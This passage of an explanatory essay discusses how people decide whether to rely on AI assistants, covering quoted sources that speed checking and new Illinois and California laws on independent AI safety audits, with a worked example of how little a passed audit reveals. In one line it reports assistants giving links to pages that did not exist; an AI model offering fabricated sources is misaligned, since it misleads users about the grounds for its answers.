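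Sources work differently, because they make checking faster. If an assistant shows the line of the tax guidance it relied on, and that cuts a check from two minutes to half a minute, the bar for relying on it unchecked rises from 0.80 to 0.95. He would check more often and still spend less time. The interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links largely for this reason, though several had been given links to pages that didn't exist. Few user studies have compared the different kinds of help, according to *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), so it is less clear which works best overall.

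### Audits and the new state laws

An outside audit could in principle supply evidence about severe failures that no customer can collect. Illinois passed the first American law to require one every year, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must be independent, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may black out trade secrets and security details. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins'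 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, and on the reports it publishes with new models. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon. The auditor doesn't measure how often the company's models are right, so a clean audit can't replace any of the bookkeeper's tests on receipts.

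The audit would be of some use to a person who relies on the company's promises about dangerous models. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, so a company that skipped a promised safety test would risk exposure. But the company writes its own framework. It can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it decides how much a model must change before it must publish a new report. A company with modest promises could pass the audit easily.

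TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The objection has some merit because the auditor must decide whether a company has "substantially complied". A company also chooses and pays its own auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year.

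Passing an audit is weak evidence that a company is careful if nearly every company passes. Suppose half of the audited companies are careful, and 95% of the careful ones and 70% of the careless ones pass. A pass then raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. Users should therefore pay more attention to the deviations an auditor lists than to whether there was an audit. They also shouldn't hold a missing audit against small developers, because the Act doesn't require one from them.

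California has started with the auditors, for whom a state agency will set criteria under SB 813. The law calls them "independent verification organizations", and they must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither SB 813 nor the other law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 obliges any developer to have an audit, although CBS News headlined its report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out any state endorsement of an AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows the standards is relevant but doesn't decide the case.

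The companion law requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not work for a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They also may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

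These rules should make an auditor's report a more truthful cue, but the audits they cover are narrow. Both laws define a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a registered auditor can do the job properly without asking the model anything about tax. A separate California law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Those audits may be more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot than any of the others will be to the bookkeeper.
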